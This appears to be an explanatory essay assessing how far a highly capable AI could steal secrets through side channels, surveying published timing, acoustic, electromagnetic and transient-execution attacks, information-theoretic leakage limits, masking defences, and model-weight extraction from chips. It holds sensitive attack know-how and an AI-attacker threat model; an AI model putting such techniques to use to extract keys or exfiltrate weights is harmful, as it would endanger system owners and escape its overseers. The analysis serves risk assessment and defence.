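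- **How did the sensor get there?** Researchers may simply assume a hijacked camera or a phone left in the room. That can be reasonable, but it is a separate step that could fail.
- **What was the target doing?** Check whether anyone would run it that way in ordinary use, and for long enough.
- **Do the best figures belong together?** The longest distance, the shortest recording and the brightest room may come from different trials.
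- **How many devices did the researchers try, and how did they choose them?** Six leaky readers out of six would suggest a common problem, and six out of sixty a less common one.
- **How often did the attack succeed?** One recovered key shows that the method can work. It takes repeated trials to show how reliable it is.
- **What stopped the researchers from going further?** It may have been the noise, or only the length of the corridor.
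- **What has changed since?** Look for patches, withdrawn products and broken algorithms, and also for follow-up papers that extend the attack.

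## What has been extracted, from how far and how fast

Ten attacks published from 2003 to 2026 give a rough scale for judging claims about AI. In one, the attacker was half a mile away, and in others, the attacker's program ran on the victim's own processor.

### From half a mile to half a metre

In 2003, Brumley and Boneh recovered a web server's 1024-bit RSA key over their own campus network (*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*). They attacked from a computer in another building about half a mile away, with three routers in between, using about 1.4 million requests over roughly two hours. Most people at the time believed that timing attacks worked only on simple devices such as smart cards, because they expected a web server's other work to hide small differences in timing.

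The useful timing difference was only about 0.05 per cent of each decryption, so variation in network delay mattered more than distance. Brumley and Boneh concluded that a server is vulnerable on any network whose delays vary by less than a millisecond. Crosby, Wallach and Riedi report in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks* that the attack did not work across the wider internet.

Tiny changes to the software also affected the timing. When Brumley and Boneh added six do-nothing instructions to a test program, the timing difference for one bit of the key reversed. Blinding, the defence Kocher had described in 1996, stopped the attack. OpenSSL, the encryption library they had attacked, then switched blinding on by default.

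In *RSA Key Extraction via Low-Bandwidth Acoustic Cryptanalysis*, Genkin, Shamir and Tromer recovered a 4096-bit RSA key from the sound of a laptop within an hour. Sound had seemed even less promising because most microphones pick up nothing above about 20,000 vibrations a second, while a laptop's processor goes through billions of cycles, and a survey of the field had predicted that acoustic measurements would be poor. The attack worked with an ordinary mobile phone beside the laptop, and with a more sensitive microphone ten metres away. Ten metres is the longest distance they report; their website gives only four metres for the microphone, and 30 centimetres for the phone.

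The laptop had to decrypt messages that the attackers had chosen. This was realistic at the time because a popular email plug-in decrypted incoming messages automatically. Some laptops leaked much more than others, and older ones tended to leak most. The encryption software's developers released a corrected version when the researchers published.

It had taken the researchers almost a decade to get that far. In 2004 Shamir and Tromer reported that different keys made different sounds, but they had to open the computer's case and put the microphone 20 centimetres away, and they could not extract a key from the recording. Attacks using radio emissions were much faster than those using sound. In 2015 the group used cheap radio receivers to extract keys from laptops about half a metre away in a few seconds.

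### Typing and chatbot topics

Each key on a keyboard makes a slightly different sound. In 2023 Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad trained a neural network on recordings of a MacBook Pro's keyboard. It correctly identified 95 per cent of key presses recorded by a phone 17 centimetres away, and 93 per cent of those recorded over a Zoom call. If mistakes are independent, a network that is 95 per cent accurate per key would get a random ten-character password entirely right about 60 per cent of the time.

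However, the recordings were easy to work with because the researchers trained and tested the network on the same laptop and pressed each of 36 keys 25 times in a row instead of typing normally. In 2024 Taheritajar and Rahaeimehr tried to recover text from ordinary typing in more realistic conditions and reported an average success rate of 43 per cent. Their result shows that the 95 per cent figure is a poor guide to what could be recovered from a microphone in an office. But the two studies used different methods and measures of success, so the gap between their results doesn't show how much background noise matters.

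An eavesdropper can also learn something about a chatbot conversation without decrypting it. Many chatbots send their replies in small encrypted pieces, and anyone watching the network traffic can see the size and timing of each piece. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used this to tell whether a conversation was about a chosen topic, such as money laundering. They tested 28 language models, assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For many of the models, every conversation they flagged was on the topic, but they caught only 5 to 20 per cent of the conversations that were.

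If a hundred out of a million conversations were about money laundering, that would mean finding between 5 and 20 of those hundred with no false alarms. This could be very dangerous for a dissident. But the eavesdropper learns only whether a conversation is about the topic and doesn't see any of the text.

### With a hand on the hardware

Cloud companies sell protected servers that encrypt their memory so that even someone standing in the data centre shouldn't be able to read it. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto, Genkin and colleagues used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to monitor the connection between processor and memory, and recovered secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD servers. One was the signing key that an Intel server uses to prove its protection is genuine.

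The attack is cheap, but somebody has to open the server and fit the equipment. An AI that controls only software would need a person or a robot to do this. Intel and AMD both exclude this kind of physical attack from what their protection is meant to cover.

Researchers have also targeted the chips that run neural networks. In *TPUXtract* (2024), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues held a probe close to Google's Edge TPU, a small chip used in cameras and similar devices. They used its electromagnetic emissions to work out the structure of the networks it was running, such as the type and size of each layer, with 99.91 per cent accuracy. They did not recover the weights, the numbers a network learns in training. Horvath and colleagues did recover weights in *BarraCUDA* (2025), from image-recognition networks on small Nvidia boards. A large language model in a data centre has vastly more weights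 and runs across many chips, so neither experiment comes close to showing that someone could copy such a model this way.

### Programs on the same machine

Transient execution attacks are the fastest in this group, but the attacker must already be able to run a program on the target machine. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results but leaves traces, for instance in the cache, and attackers can read secrets from those traces. Spectre, the best-known example, became public in 2018. Manufacturers and software developers have since added many defences, but three attacks in 2026 got past some of them.

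*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on Cloudflare's shared servers that read another program's login token. According to the paper, Cloudflare had thought itself safe because the best earlier attack on the same system leaked 120 bits an hour, and the company's monitoring relied on attacks being too slow to reveal anything sensitive within 30 seconds. The new attack reached 12 bits a second, 360 times as fast.

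The top speed came from favourable conditions. The researchers, two of whom work for Cloudflare, ran the attack at night, with the attacking program and its target on the same machine, which was only 10 to 25 per cent busy. The target was their own program, so they never touched a customer's data. The attack failed more often when the machine was busier. Still, the test was much more realistic than most because it ran on the live service with its defences switched on.

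In *TONTOU*, Trujillo and Yan attacked the kernel, the core of the operating system, which has access to all of a computer's memory. They caused wrong predictions on three of the four Intel and AMD processor models they tried, but built a complete attack for only one, an AMD Zen 2. On that machine they read protected memory at an average of 5.47 bytes a second, with 91.97 per cent accuracy.

Researchers searched computer memory for the file that stores the administrator's password as a scrambled hash. They ran the search ten times, for 18 minutes on average, and found the file in five of them. The headline of Antipov (2026), *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров*, says that hackers get the administrator's password in 18 minutes, but the article says that the experiments took place only on local machines. Someone who gets the hash still has to guess passwords until one matches, which is easy for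 a weak password and hopeless for a long random one.

AMD told the researchers that it planned a fix. Intel paid them a reward but said no fix was necessary, because whether anyone could exploit the effect in practice "depends on many factors". The obvious remedy, cleaning up the processor's prediction hardware a second time, looks workable on AMD chips but might make the attack more reliable on some Intel ones, according to MIT News' *New type of attack can slip past computer processor defenses*.

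The third attack comes from VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam. VUSec's *Branch Target Reuse* (2026) reports reading memory at 8 bytes a second on recent Intel processors running Linux, again to obtain the administrator's password hash. The extraction takes three to five minutes, according to OpenNET's *BTR* (2026). Five minutes at that rate yields only 2,400 bytes, so the attackers had to know where to look.

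VUSec tried two other targets with less success. In the Firefox browser, the group estimated that it could extract tens of bytes a second but did not build a complete attack. In Oracle's GraalVM, which runs programs written in several languages, the system's own activity wiped out the traces before the researchers could use them. Oracle and the Linux developers have since released fixes.

### The ten attacks side by side

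The table includes the smart-card attack from the previous section. There is no public record of anyone using any of these ten attacks against a real victim.

| Attack | Secret | Where the attacker was | Speed and success | What the researchers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server timing, Brumley and Boneh | 1024-bit RSA key | Half a mile away on the same network | About 2 hours and 1.4 million requests | A server on a campus network |
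| Laptop sound, Genkin and colleagues | 4096-bit RSA key | Beside the laptop with a phone, or 10 metres away with a better microphone | Within an hour, on some laptops | Laptops of various makes and ages |
| Power light, Nassi and colleagues | 256-bit signing key | 16 metres away with a hijacked camera | 65 minutes of filming | A smart card with a known flaw |
| Keyboard sound, Harrison and colleagues | Single key presses | 17 centimetres away with a phone, or on a Zoom call | 95% correct by phone, 93% by Zoom | One model of laptop |
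| Memory connection, Chuang and colleagues | Signing keys | Inside the server | Keys recovered from fully updated machines | Intel and AMD servers |
| Chip emission, Kurian and colleagues | Structure of a neural network | At the chip with a probe | 99.91% accuracy | Google's Edge TPU |
| Chatbot traffic, McDonald and Bar Or | Whether a chat is on a chosen topic | Anywhere the encrypted traffic passes | For many models, 5–20% of matches found with no false alarms | 28 language models |
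| Shared server, Schwarzl and colleagues | Login token | In a program on the same server | Up to 12 bits a second, 99.16% accuracy | Cloudflare's live service |
| TONTOU, Trujillo and Yan | Kernel memory | In a program on the same computer | 5.47 bytes a second, 91.97% accuracy | One AMD Zen 2 machine |
| Branch Target Reuse, VUSec | Password hash | In a program on the same computer | 8 bytes a second | Intel processors running Linux |

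### Six seconds or 5,800 years

How long extraction takes depends on how much data the attacker wants. At TONTOU's 5.47 bytes a second, a 32-byte key takes 32 ÷ 5.47, or about 6 seconds. A neural network with 500 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, is a terabyte (a trillion bytes). At the same speed, it would take about 183 billion seconds, or 5,800 years.

The whole theft would more realistically take minutes or tens of minutes than six seconds, with a fair chance of failure. Before reading anything, Trujillo and Yan had to get past a defence that hides where the kernel sits in memory, which typically took about nine minutes. The attacker must also find the key. If 91.97 per cent accuracy means that about one byte in twelve is wrong, a 32-byte key will usually contain two or three wrong bytes, so the attacker will have to read it more than once.

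The larger figure has much more room for error. Cloudflare's engineers had not anticipated a 360-fold improvement, but even with the same improvement, TONTOU would take 16 years to copy the terabyte. Copying it in a month would require a leak about 70,000 times faster than the published speed. An attacker could also split the work among machines that hold the same data, but would need thousands of them to finish within a year at the published speed.

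An attacker who can leak only a few bytes a second might still get a terabyte of data by stealing a key or login token and using it to download the data in the ordinary way. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, the download would take a little over two hours. The leak is too slow to carry the terabyte itself, but a defender also needs to ask what a stolen key would unlock and whether anyone would notice the download.

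### What makes a secret easy to take

Most of the secrets in the table are small, and many have a structure that helps the attacker. To recover a 1,024-bit RSA key, Brumley and Boneh only had to measure about 256 bits, the first half of one of the two large prime numbers the key depends on. They could then calculate the rest with a known mathematical method. An attacker can also use the public key to check whether a candidate key is right. Neural network weights offer much less help of this kind, because knowing a quarter of them doesn't let anyone calculate the others.

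Knowing where to look can make up for a slow leak. At 5.47 bytes a second, reading all 16 gigabytes of memory in the computer used for the TONTOU experiment would take more than 90 years. Trujillo and Yan found the password file within minutes because they knew how it begins and could rule out large areas of memory. This works for a file with a standard format, but not for finding an interesting remark in a stranger's notes.

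Knowledge of the device matters just as much. Genkin and colleagues designed their attack around one program's way of doing arithmetic, and Harrison and colleagues trained their network on the same keyboard they attacked. Cloudflare uses nearly identical processors throughout its network, which Schwarzl and colleagues say helps an attacker, since an attack tuned on one machine will probably work on another. But the version of TONTOU that worked on AMD's Zen 2 failed on Zen 4, a later AMD design. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could attack an unfamiliar machine without first studying it.

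Nearly all the key thefts also depended on the victim repeating the same operation. The web server answered 1.4 million requests, the smart card signed for 65 minutes and the laptop decrypted messages for up to an hour, each using a single key throughout. A device's owner can therefore do a lot to prevent such thefts by limiting how often the device uses a key, or by changing keys regularly. An attacker can sometimes force the repetition, as Brumley and Boneh did by sending requests, but a limit on requests would have slowed them.

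Attacks from farther away are generally slower. Dividing the number of bits the attacker had to obtain by the time taken gives a rate for each key theft. The rate was about 0.04 bits a second for the web server half a mile away, about 0.07 for the camera at 16 metres, about 0.3 for the microphones, and 44 for TONTOU, which ran on the same chip as its target. These figures come from different devices, secrets and decades, so they are not a sound basis for predicting the speed at other distances. Comparisons within single experiments are better evidence of the effect of distance. Genkin and colleagues needed a more sensitive microphone to go from the desk to ten metres, and the camera attack needed a dark room at its full range.

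The chatbot attack is an exception because a network delivers the exact size of each encrypted piece, so an eavesdropper in another country sees the same sizes as one in the next room. A rule about distance applies only to signals that fade with distance.

### Has anyone used them?

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited its weakness in the previous three years, according to The Hacker News. But Schwarzl and colleagues' attack ran without being caught by the company's own detection system. If the search of past records relied on similar signals, it could have missed a similar attack.

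Other attacks would be even harder to notice. A microphone or camera leaves no trace on the victim's computer, and recording encrypted traffic doesn't change it. But 1.4 million failed connections to a web server within two hours would show up in any decent log, so a lack of reports is better evidence that no one has used that attack.

A lack of public reports is good evidence that an attack is not in widespread use, but poor evidence that a spy agency has not used it in a few careful operations. Suppose, for illustration, that each use has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that no use has become public is 80 per cent after one use and about 1 per cent after 20 independent uses.

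Genkin and colleagues recall that MI5, the British security service, used a telephone tap to listen to a cipher machine in the Egyptian embassy and worked out its secret setting, or key, from the sound. This was before modern computers, and the machine had moving parts that clicked. The public learned of the operation decades later, from the 1987 memoirs of former MI5 officer Peter Wright, so anyone relying on the public record until then would have concluded that nobody stole keys by listening.

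If no criminal has ever used one of these attacks, that may only be because criminals have easier options. Someone who can run a program on a victim's computer may well find an ordinary software bug or a password in a text file, and has little reason to spend months studying the processor. The lack of known cases is good evidence that side channels have not been worth the trouble for most attackers so far, but much weaker evidence that the attacks don't work outside the laboratory. This evidence could also quickly go out of date if the expert work took much less effort.

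## What a measurement can contain: limits that hold for any observer

Published attacks show the least an attacker can do. To show that an attack cannot work, we need a limit that holds for every attacker, including one far cleverer than anyone who has tried. Information theory, the mathematics of how much a signal can convey, provides such a limit. This limit depends on how much a recording reveals about the secret, not on how the attacker analyses the recording.

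### Measuring a leak in bits

Mutual information is the average number of bits a measurement reveals about a secret. It equals the uncertainty about the secret before the measurement minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 equally likely values, or 13.3 bits of uncertainty. A sound that always shows whether the first digit is odd or even halves the possibilities, so it provides one bit. If the sound indicates the right answer only three times in four, it provides 0.19 bits, and if it is right half the time, it provides none.

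Kocher's figure of just under 4 bits for the number of 1s in a DES key is a mutual information. The mutual information between titotal's chat log and the name of the employee's first cat is near zero.

Mutual information is an average, so a low value can hide an occasional leak of the whole key. *Making Masking Security Proofs Concrete* (Duc, Faust and Standaert, 2015) describes two hypothetical attacks that each find the key with a single guess one time in a hundred. The first reveals the whole key in one case out of a hundred and nothing in the others. The second always narrows the key down to 100 equally likely candidates, which the attacker can then try in turn. For a 128-bit key, the first attack yields 1.28 bits on average and the second about 121. An attacker who used the first on a thousand targets could still expect to get ten complete keys.

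### Why better analysis adds nothing

In a side-channel attack, the key affects what the device does, the device's activity affects the recording, and the attacker's analysis turns the recording into a guess. No step in this chain can increase the information about the key, a theorem called the data processing inequality.

The analyst learns about the key only through the recording, so if two keys are equally likely to produce any given recording, no method of analysis can tell them apart.

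A filter that removes background hum may make a key much easier to find, but the information was already in the recording. Likewise, a neural network can make the key easier to find but cannot add information about it to the recording. In the usual approach, described in *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables* (2025), attackers collect recordings for which they know the secret, then train a model to estimate how likely each possible secret is, given a new recording. A larger network may estimate these probabilities better, but it cannot improve on estimates that are already exact.

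Anything the attacker already knows about the secret is separate from what the measurement reveals. If a password comes from a list of a million common ones, the attacker starts with only about 20 bits of uncertainty, however long the password is.

### How many traces a key needs

Suppose that each trace contains one useful measurement, made up of a part that depends on the secret plus Gaussian noise, the bell-curve kind that arises when many small disturbances add up. The measurement then carries at most

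C = ½ log₂(1 + SNR)

bits. Roughly speaking, the number of signal levels an observer can tell apart is the spread of the whole measurement divided by the spread of the noise. With spread measured as standard deviation, that ratio is the square root of 1 + SNR, and its logarithm gives the number of bits.

If the noise in each trace is independent, the total information is at most the sum of what each trace carries. A random key of k bits has k bits of uncertainty, so an attacker needs at least k/C traces to be sure of it, where C is the most bits of information one trace can carry.

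At an SNR of 0.01, C is about 0.00718 bits per trace, so recovering a 128-bit key takes at least 128 ÷ 0.00718, or about 17,800 traces. If the device uses its key once a second, recording that many traces takes about five hours. For weak signals C is close to 0.72 times the SNR, so a signal with a tenth of the SNR needs ten times as many traces.

| SNR | Most bits per trace | Fewest traces for a 128-bit key | Fewest traces if the attacker guesses the last 40 bits |
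|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 256 | 176 |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 1,860 | 1,280 |
| 0.01 | 0.0072 | 17,800 | 12,300 |
| 0.001 | 0.00072 | 178,000 | 122,000 |

The last column assumes that the attacker finds part of the key by brute-force search. An attacker who has learned 88 bits of the key has about 1.1 trillion candidates left, and a computer that tests a billion a second can try them all in about 18 minutes. At an SNR of 0.01, this search lowers the minimum from 17,800 traces to 12,300.

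More computing power helps only a little. Each time an attacker doubles the number of keys they can test, they need one bit less from the measurements, which saves about 139 traces at this SNR. An attacker with a million times as much computing power would still need about 9,500 traces.

The assumption of one useful measurement per trace matters much more. Many chips process a 128-bit key one byte at a time, and a detailed trace may contain a useful measurement for each of the 16 bytes. Each byte then needs about 1,100 traces, but the same traces serve for all 16. In Kocher and colleagues' example, a trace had 5,000 points. If every point had an SNR of 0.01 and independent noise, the formula's minimum for finding the key would fall to four traces. Most points in a real trace have little to do with the key, but anyone who cites a minimum number of traces should say how many useful points it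 assumes.

### How close real attacks come

In 2019 de Chérisey, Guilley and colleagues, in *Best Information is Most Successful*, proved a version of this limit that covers any success rate. If an attacker finds an n-bit secret with probability P after q traces, then

n − (1 − P) log₂(2ⁿ − 1) − H(P) ≤ q × I

Here, I is the mutual information per trace, which is at most C under Gaussian noise, and H(P) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the attack succeeds. The left side is the least information an attacker needs to succeed with probability P. As P approaches 1, the left side approaches n bits, which gives the simple rule above. With no traces, the right side is zero and P can only be 1 in 2ⁿ, the chance of a blind guess.

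To have an even chance of finding a 128-bit key, an attacker must learn at least 63 bits of information about it, which takes about 8,800 traces at an SNR of 0.01. The inequality gives a weaker limit at low success rates. It allows a one per cent chance of success after only 167 traces, although with Gaussian noise the real chance would be minute.

De Chérisey and colleagues compared their inequality with a simulated attack on a key byte at an SNR of one in 100,000. The attack used the best possible analysis, with full knowledge of how the device leaked, and needed about 1.5 million traces to succeed nine times in ten. The inequality gives a minimum of about 930,000. They also fitted a curve to their simulations, which gave a closer estimate of 1.3 million, but they did not prove that the curve holds for all attacks.

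They then applied the fitted curve to traces from the DPA Contest, a public competition begun in 2008 in which contestants tried to extract a 56-bit DES key from a test board's power use. The researchers split the problem into eight parts, following how DES processes its key, and picked the best of the 20,003 points in each trace. The curve predicted that 99 per cent success would take between 107 and 243 traces, depending on the part, while a standard attack needed between 190 and 450.

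De Chérisey and colleagues predicted a limit for attacks that use one point, and concluded that the contestants had left little room for improvement. The winning attack needed only 45 traces on average, but it didn't break that limit because it combined three points from each of two stages of the calculation. The researchers calculated that using a second point cuts the predicted number of traces for one part of the key from 112 to 73.

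Some attacks on real products are much further from the limit. In the smart-card attack, the length of each signature's random number reveals 2 bits on average, if the attacker can time the signature perfectly. An attack that uses only this information would therefore need at least 128 signatures to recover a 256-bit key. Jancar and colleagues needed 2,100, so better timing or better mathematics might reduce the number of signatures by a factor of up to 16.

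Collecting the minimum number of traces doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) applies the same kind of limit to eavesdroppers on a network, and states that the limit cannot predict what real attacks will achieve.

### Splitting a secret into random shares

Designers can deliberately reduce how much a measurement can reveal. In a defence called masking, the device splits each secret value into random shares and computes only with those. To hide one bit, it can use a random bit as the first share and record in the second whether the secret bit differs from the first. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the secret is, so even a perfect recording of one share reveals nothing about the secret. The device picks a new random bit for every run, so averaging many recordings of one share doesn't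 help.

An attacker therefore has to read every share from the same run and combine them, and the errors compound. Suppose the recording lets the attacker guess each share correctly 55 per cent of the time. Combining the guesses for two shares gives the right secret bit 50.5 per cent of the time, and for three shares only 50.05 per cent. The number of runs an attacker needs grows as the inverse square of the advantage over chance, so each extra share here multiplies that number by 100.

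Researchers had known since 1999 that masking has this exponential effect on one specialised attack. Duc and colleagues proved a limit for any attack that tries to recover the key, but this limit was much weaker than the one their simulations suggested. They conjectured that the number of traces needed is roughly a small constant divided by Iᵈ, where I is the mutual information between one share and its part of the recording, and d is the number of shares.

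Proving something close to Duc et al.'s conjectured bound for a single masked value took eight years. Masure, Rioul and Standaert (2022), in *A Nearly Tight Proof of Duc et al.'s Conjectured Security Bound*, came within a factor that depends on the number of values the secret can take (256 for a byte). Béguinot, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Removing the Field Size Loss from Duc et al.'s Conjectured Bound*, removed that factor for the most common kinds of masking. In their simulated attacks on masked values, the number of traces needed was close to what de Chérisey and colleagues' inequality gives.

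By this result, if each share has an SNR of 0.01, every extra share raises the minimum number of traces about a hundredfold. The 17,800 traces for a 128-bit key become 1.8 million with two shares and 180 million with three. At one trace a second, the attacker needs five hours without masking, three weeks with two shares and nearly six years with three. The defender's workload grows much less, since running time and memory increase at most with the square of the number of shares.

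These gains depend on two conditions. The first is enough noise, because an attacker who can read every share clearly only has to combine them. In Duc and colleagues' simulations, masking had its full effect once the SNR of each share was below about 0.1.

The second condition, that each share leaks separately, often fails in practice. If a processor overwrites one share with the other, its power use can depend on which bits change, and with two shares the pattern of changed bits is the secret itself. Duc and colleagues say that this kind of leak typically halves the protection in software, so four shares work about as well as two should.

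In 2023, Masure and Standaert's *Prouff & Rivain's Formal Security Proof of Masking, Revisited* extended the proofs from a single value to a whole encryption method, and to attackers who choose the messages. They still had to assume that the step that renews the shares leaks nothing, an assumption they call unrealistic. After the paper was published, two other researchers each found a flaw in it. Masure and Standaert corrected one theorem and deleted the section that contained the other flaw. The rest of the paper didn't rely on that section.

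A proof is still a better basis for an upper limit than a series of failed attacks. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) examines designs that save effort by masking only part of a calculation. An earlier version reported no recovered keys in 160 trials, and on that basis put the success rate of attacks on such designs below 2 per cent. However, a faulty check had been stopping the attack too early. The corrected version withdraws the figure and reports full key recovery for 12 of 15 arrangements of one type. For those designs, partial masking forces an attacker to collect more traces but doesn't prevent key recovery.

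Even a sound test can mislead if the attack is poor. Béguinot and colleagues note that attacks using neural networks come close to the best possible against two shares, but not against more. A chip with four shares may therefore resist every attack its maker tries and still be less secure than it appears.

### What the ceiling leaves out

Such a limit applies only to a particular signal recorded in a particular way. With a better microphone or a closer position, the SNR might rise from 0.01 to 0.1, and the minimum for a 128-bit key would fall from 17,800 traces to 1,860. A second sensor that picks up a different effect adds more information. So a limit calculated for sound recorded from across the room doesn't apply to a probe on the laptop's power cable.

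A designer can use the minimum number of traces to decide how often to change the key, though that minimum won't stop a patient attacker if the key stays the same. If a device with an SNR of 0.01 replaces its key after 1,000 uses, an attacker with one useful measurement per use learns at most 7.2 bits on average, leaving more than 120 bits to guess.

Attackers who choose the inputs can make a device leak more, because some messages produce much larger differences than others. An SNR measured with random messages may therefore be far too low for such an attack. Genkin and colleagues relied on chosen messages in their attack on laptops. Béguinot and colleagues leave open whether their limit holds when an attacker chooses each message based on earlier recordings.

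An attacker may also have other information about the key. With RSA, the public key determines the secret one, so a recording only reduces the computation needed to find it. Brumley and Boneh needed to measure only a quarter of the key's length and could compute the rest. The trace limit is more dependable for ciphers such as AES, where no known method of using other information does much better than testing keys one at a time, which the 40-bit guessing step already allows for.

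The formula can also fail if the description of the leak is wrong. Someone who measures the SNR at the wrong moment will find almost no signal and overestimate how many traces an attack needs. The noise may also not be Gaussian. If a fan drowns out the processor most of the time but stops now and then, the quiet moments can reveal much more than the average SNR suggests.

Mathematical proofs have the same limitation, however carefully people check them. *Machine-Checked Cardinality Bounds for Masked Barrett Reduction* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof about one masked circuit, which implies that an attacker who reads a single wire learns at most one bit about the value there. The result doesn't cover an attacker who reads two wires. Testing the actual device avoids relying on a model, but the testers may miss an attack, as Belaïd points out in *Masking Security Proofs*.

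The strongest limit applies when the signal doesn't depend on the key. The mutual information between them is then zero, so even a superintelligence with unlimited perfect recordings could only guess the key. But someone has to establish that independence for the actual hardware. Programmers had good reason to think the timing of SIKE software didn't depend on the key, until Hertzbleed showed that it could.

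## What more intelligence adds to the same hardware

The limits on what a measurement can reveal apply to every observer, but many attackers learn much less than those limits allow, and attackers can also choose what to measure. A more intelligent attacker might draw better conclusions from the same recording or train better software to analyse it. It might also discover effects that nobody has thought of measuring, or find a weakness in the cipher, so that less of the key has to leak. An AI could be very good at one of these and poor at another.

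### Three frames of a falling apple

The best-known claim about reasoning from very little data comes from Yudkowsky's short story "That Alien Message". He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame of a falling apple, though it might rank Newton's theory higher. He adds that it might even guess general relativity from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

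In a reply, titotal takes this to mean that the pictures alone would make Newton's law of gravity very probable and Einstein's theory fairly probable. titotal agrees that the AI would learn a great deal from the first few frames. Two views of a turning apple suggest that objects are solid and three-dimensional, and a third frame can show that the apple's speed is changing. But once the AI knows that the apple accelerates steadily, the 21st frame adds almost nothing to the first 20.

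The film also doesn't show masses attracting each other, the core of Newton's theory. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. With nothing else acting on them, each would move about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error that doesn't affect the argument.) If each pixel covers a millimetre, that is about a millionth of a pixel. A gentle breeze pushes an apple more than seven billion times harder. On film, two apples would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to assume an enormous unseen object below the picture.

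Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still, and to do it astronomers needed precise records of Mercury's orbit and photographs of starlight bending around the Sun during an eclipse. titotal then reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains neither theory.

Several readers thought titotal had underestimated how much the AI's own reasoning would add to the pictures. One pointed out that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same fall, so the film doesn't favour Newton's, and a mind fluent in the mathematics might find Einstein's just as simple. titotal granted that Einstein's theory might be the simplest for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but said an AI with three frames wouldn't know it. Another reader estimated that the equations take up less than a kilobyte,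 while pictures can supply megabytes. Someone answered that the AI would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera, on a planet with apples, which takes far more information than the laws.

Other readers suggested that an AI might learn some optics from background details in a real photograph, such as shadows and perhaps drops of water that bend light, and work towards relativity from there. titotal replied that a webcam records only three broad bands of colour, too few to reconstruct the spectrum of the light.

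Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one titotal attacks. An AI could think of general relativity without seeing any pictures, just as Riemann invented the geometry the theory uses before Einstein needed it. But the AI would need observations to distinguish general relativity from rival theories, and titotal argues convincingly that three frames of an apple don't provide them.

Yudkowsky's argument that an AI could guess the laws of physics from little data doesn't carry over to encryption keys, even if he is right about physics. An AI might guess those laws because they are short and simple, but a properly generated key is random, so a preference for simple answers doesn't help find it. That preference might help an attacker guess how a device leaks, which is valuable, but the attacker still needs a recording of the leakage to learn anything about the key.

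### What a photograph gives away

People also underestimate how much information ordinary data contains. In 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3, then OpenAI's latest model, had identified a Californian beach from a photograph of little more than sand, surf and a kite. Scott Alexander then tested this more carefully in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on Astral Codex Ten.

Alexander used one picture from Google Street View and several personal photographs that weren't online. Alexander took screenshots and saved them again to remove hidden location data, then mirrored each picture to make it harder to match with Street View.

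| Picture | True location | o3's best guess |
|---|---|---|
| A flat plain without landmarks | Near the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, but about 110 miles from the spot |
| Rocks and the flag of an invented country | Just north of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km |
| A student's room | A university in California | A university in Ohio, offered as an example |
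| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |
| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |

When Alexander told o3 that the river picture was from 2008, it moved the Mekong to the top of its guesses, but the spot it chose was over a thousand miles from the correct one.

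Most people would probably have said that nobody could place the rocks or the plain, but o3 seemed to rely on clues that a person could understand, such as vegetation, rock type and the colour of the sky. Willison (2025) describes a match in which o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a strong player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, although o3 had the better guess in only two of the five rounds. Alexander thought Patterson's pictures were too easy to show how far ahead o3 might be. Readers who tried their own photographs had mixed results. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, one reader's five attempts ranged from exactly right to the wrong continent.

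The pictures that o3 located must have contained enough information to find the place. Its failures are much weaker evidence that the information was missing, because newer models are far more capable and might recognise the house in Michigan. A close-up of a lawn may not contain enough information, but nobody has calculated whether it does.

o3 could read these pictures only because it had already learned what different places look like. An attacker who wants to read a key from a power trace needs similar experience, usually from recordings of a similar device, as *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* explains.

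### What trained networks have improved

Before deep learning, the standard method for learning from such recordings could handle only a few moments from each trace. According to *Learning to Localize Leakage of Cryptographic Sensitive Variables*, the method's success depended on simplifying assumptions and on someone's judgement about which moments leaked.

Neural networks automate much of this work. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek (2025) report that the best attacks can break multiple targets from a single trace of the victim, with little manual preparation. This is consistent with the limits on a measurement, because one detailed trace can contain thousands of useful points. The single-trace figure also excludes the traces used for training, which the attacker can collect from another device without the victim noticing.

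Networks can also defeat some defences. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2023) describes attacks on four protected versions of ECDSA, the signing method in the smart-card experiment, some of which used masking. The network recovered the first four bits of a secret number with 71.86 to 96.39 per cent accuracy, depending on the version, compared with 6.25 per cent for a random guess. As in the smart-card attack, an attacker can combine partial information like this from many signatures to recover the whole key.

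Applying a trained network to a different device is much harder. Sayadi, van Dijk and Jin (2026) report in *s-MDM* that performance often drops catastrophically on unfamiliar hardware because circuit boards, chips and noise vary. To address this, they generated artificial training data that imitates the variation. Their method gave consistently good results on a board with a different layout, where training on several real devices was unreliable. Training on real devices still worked better when the target was electrically identical to them.

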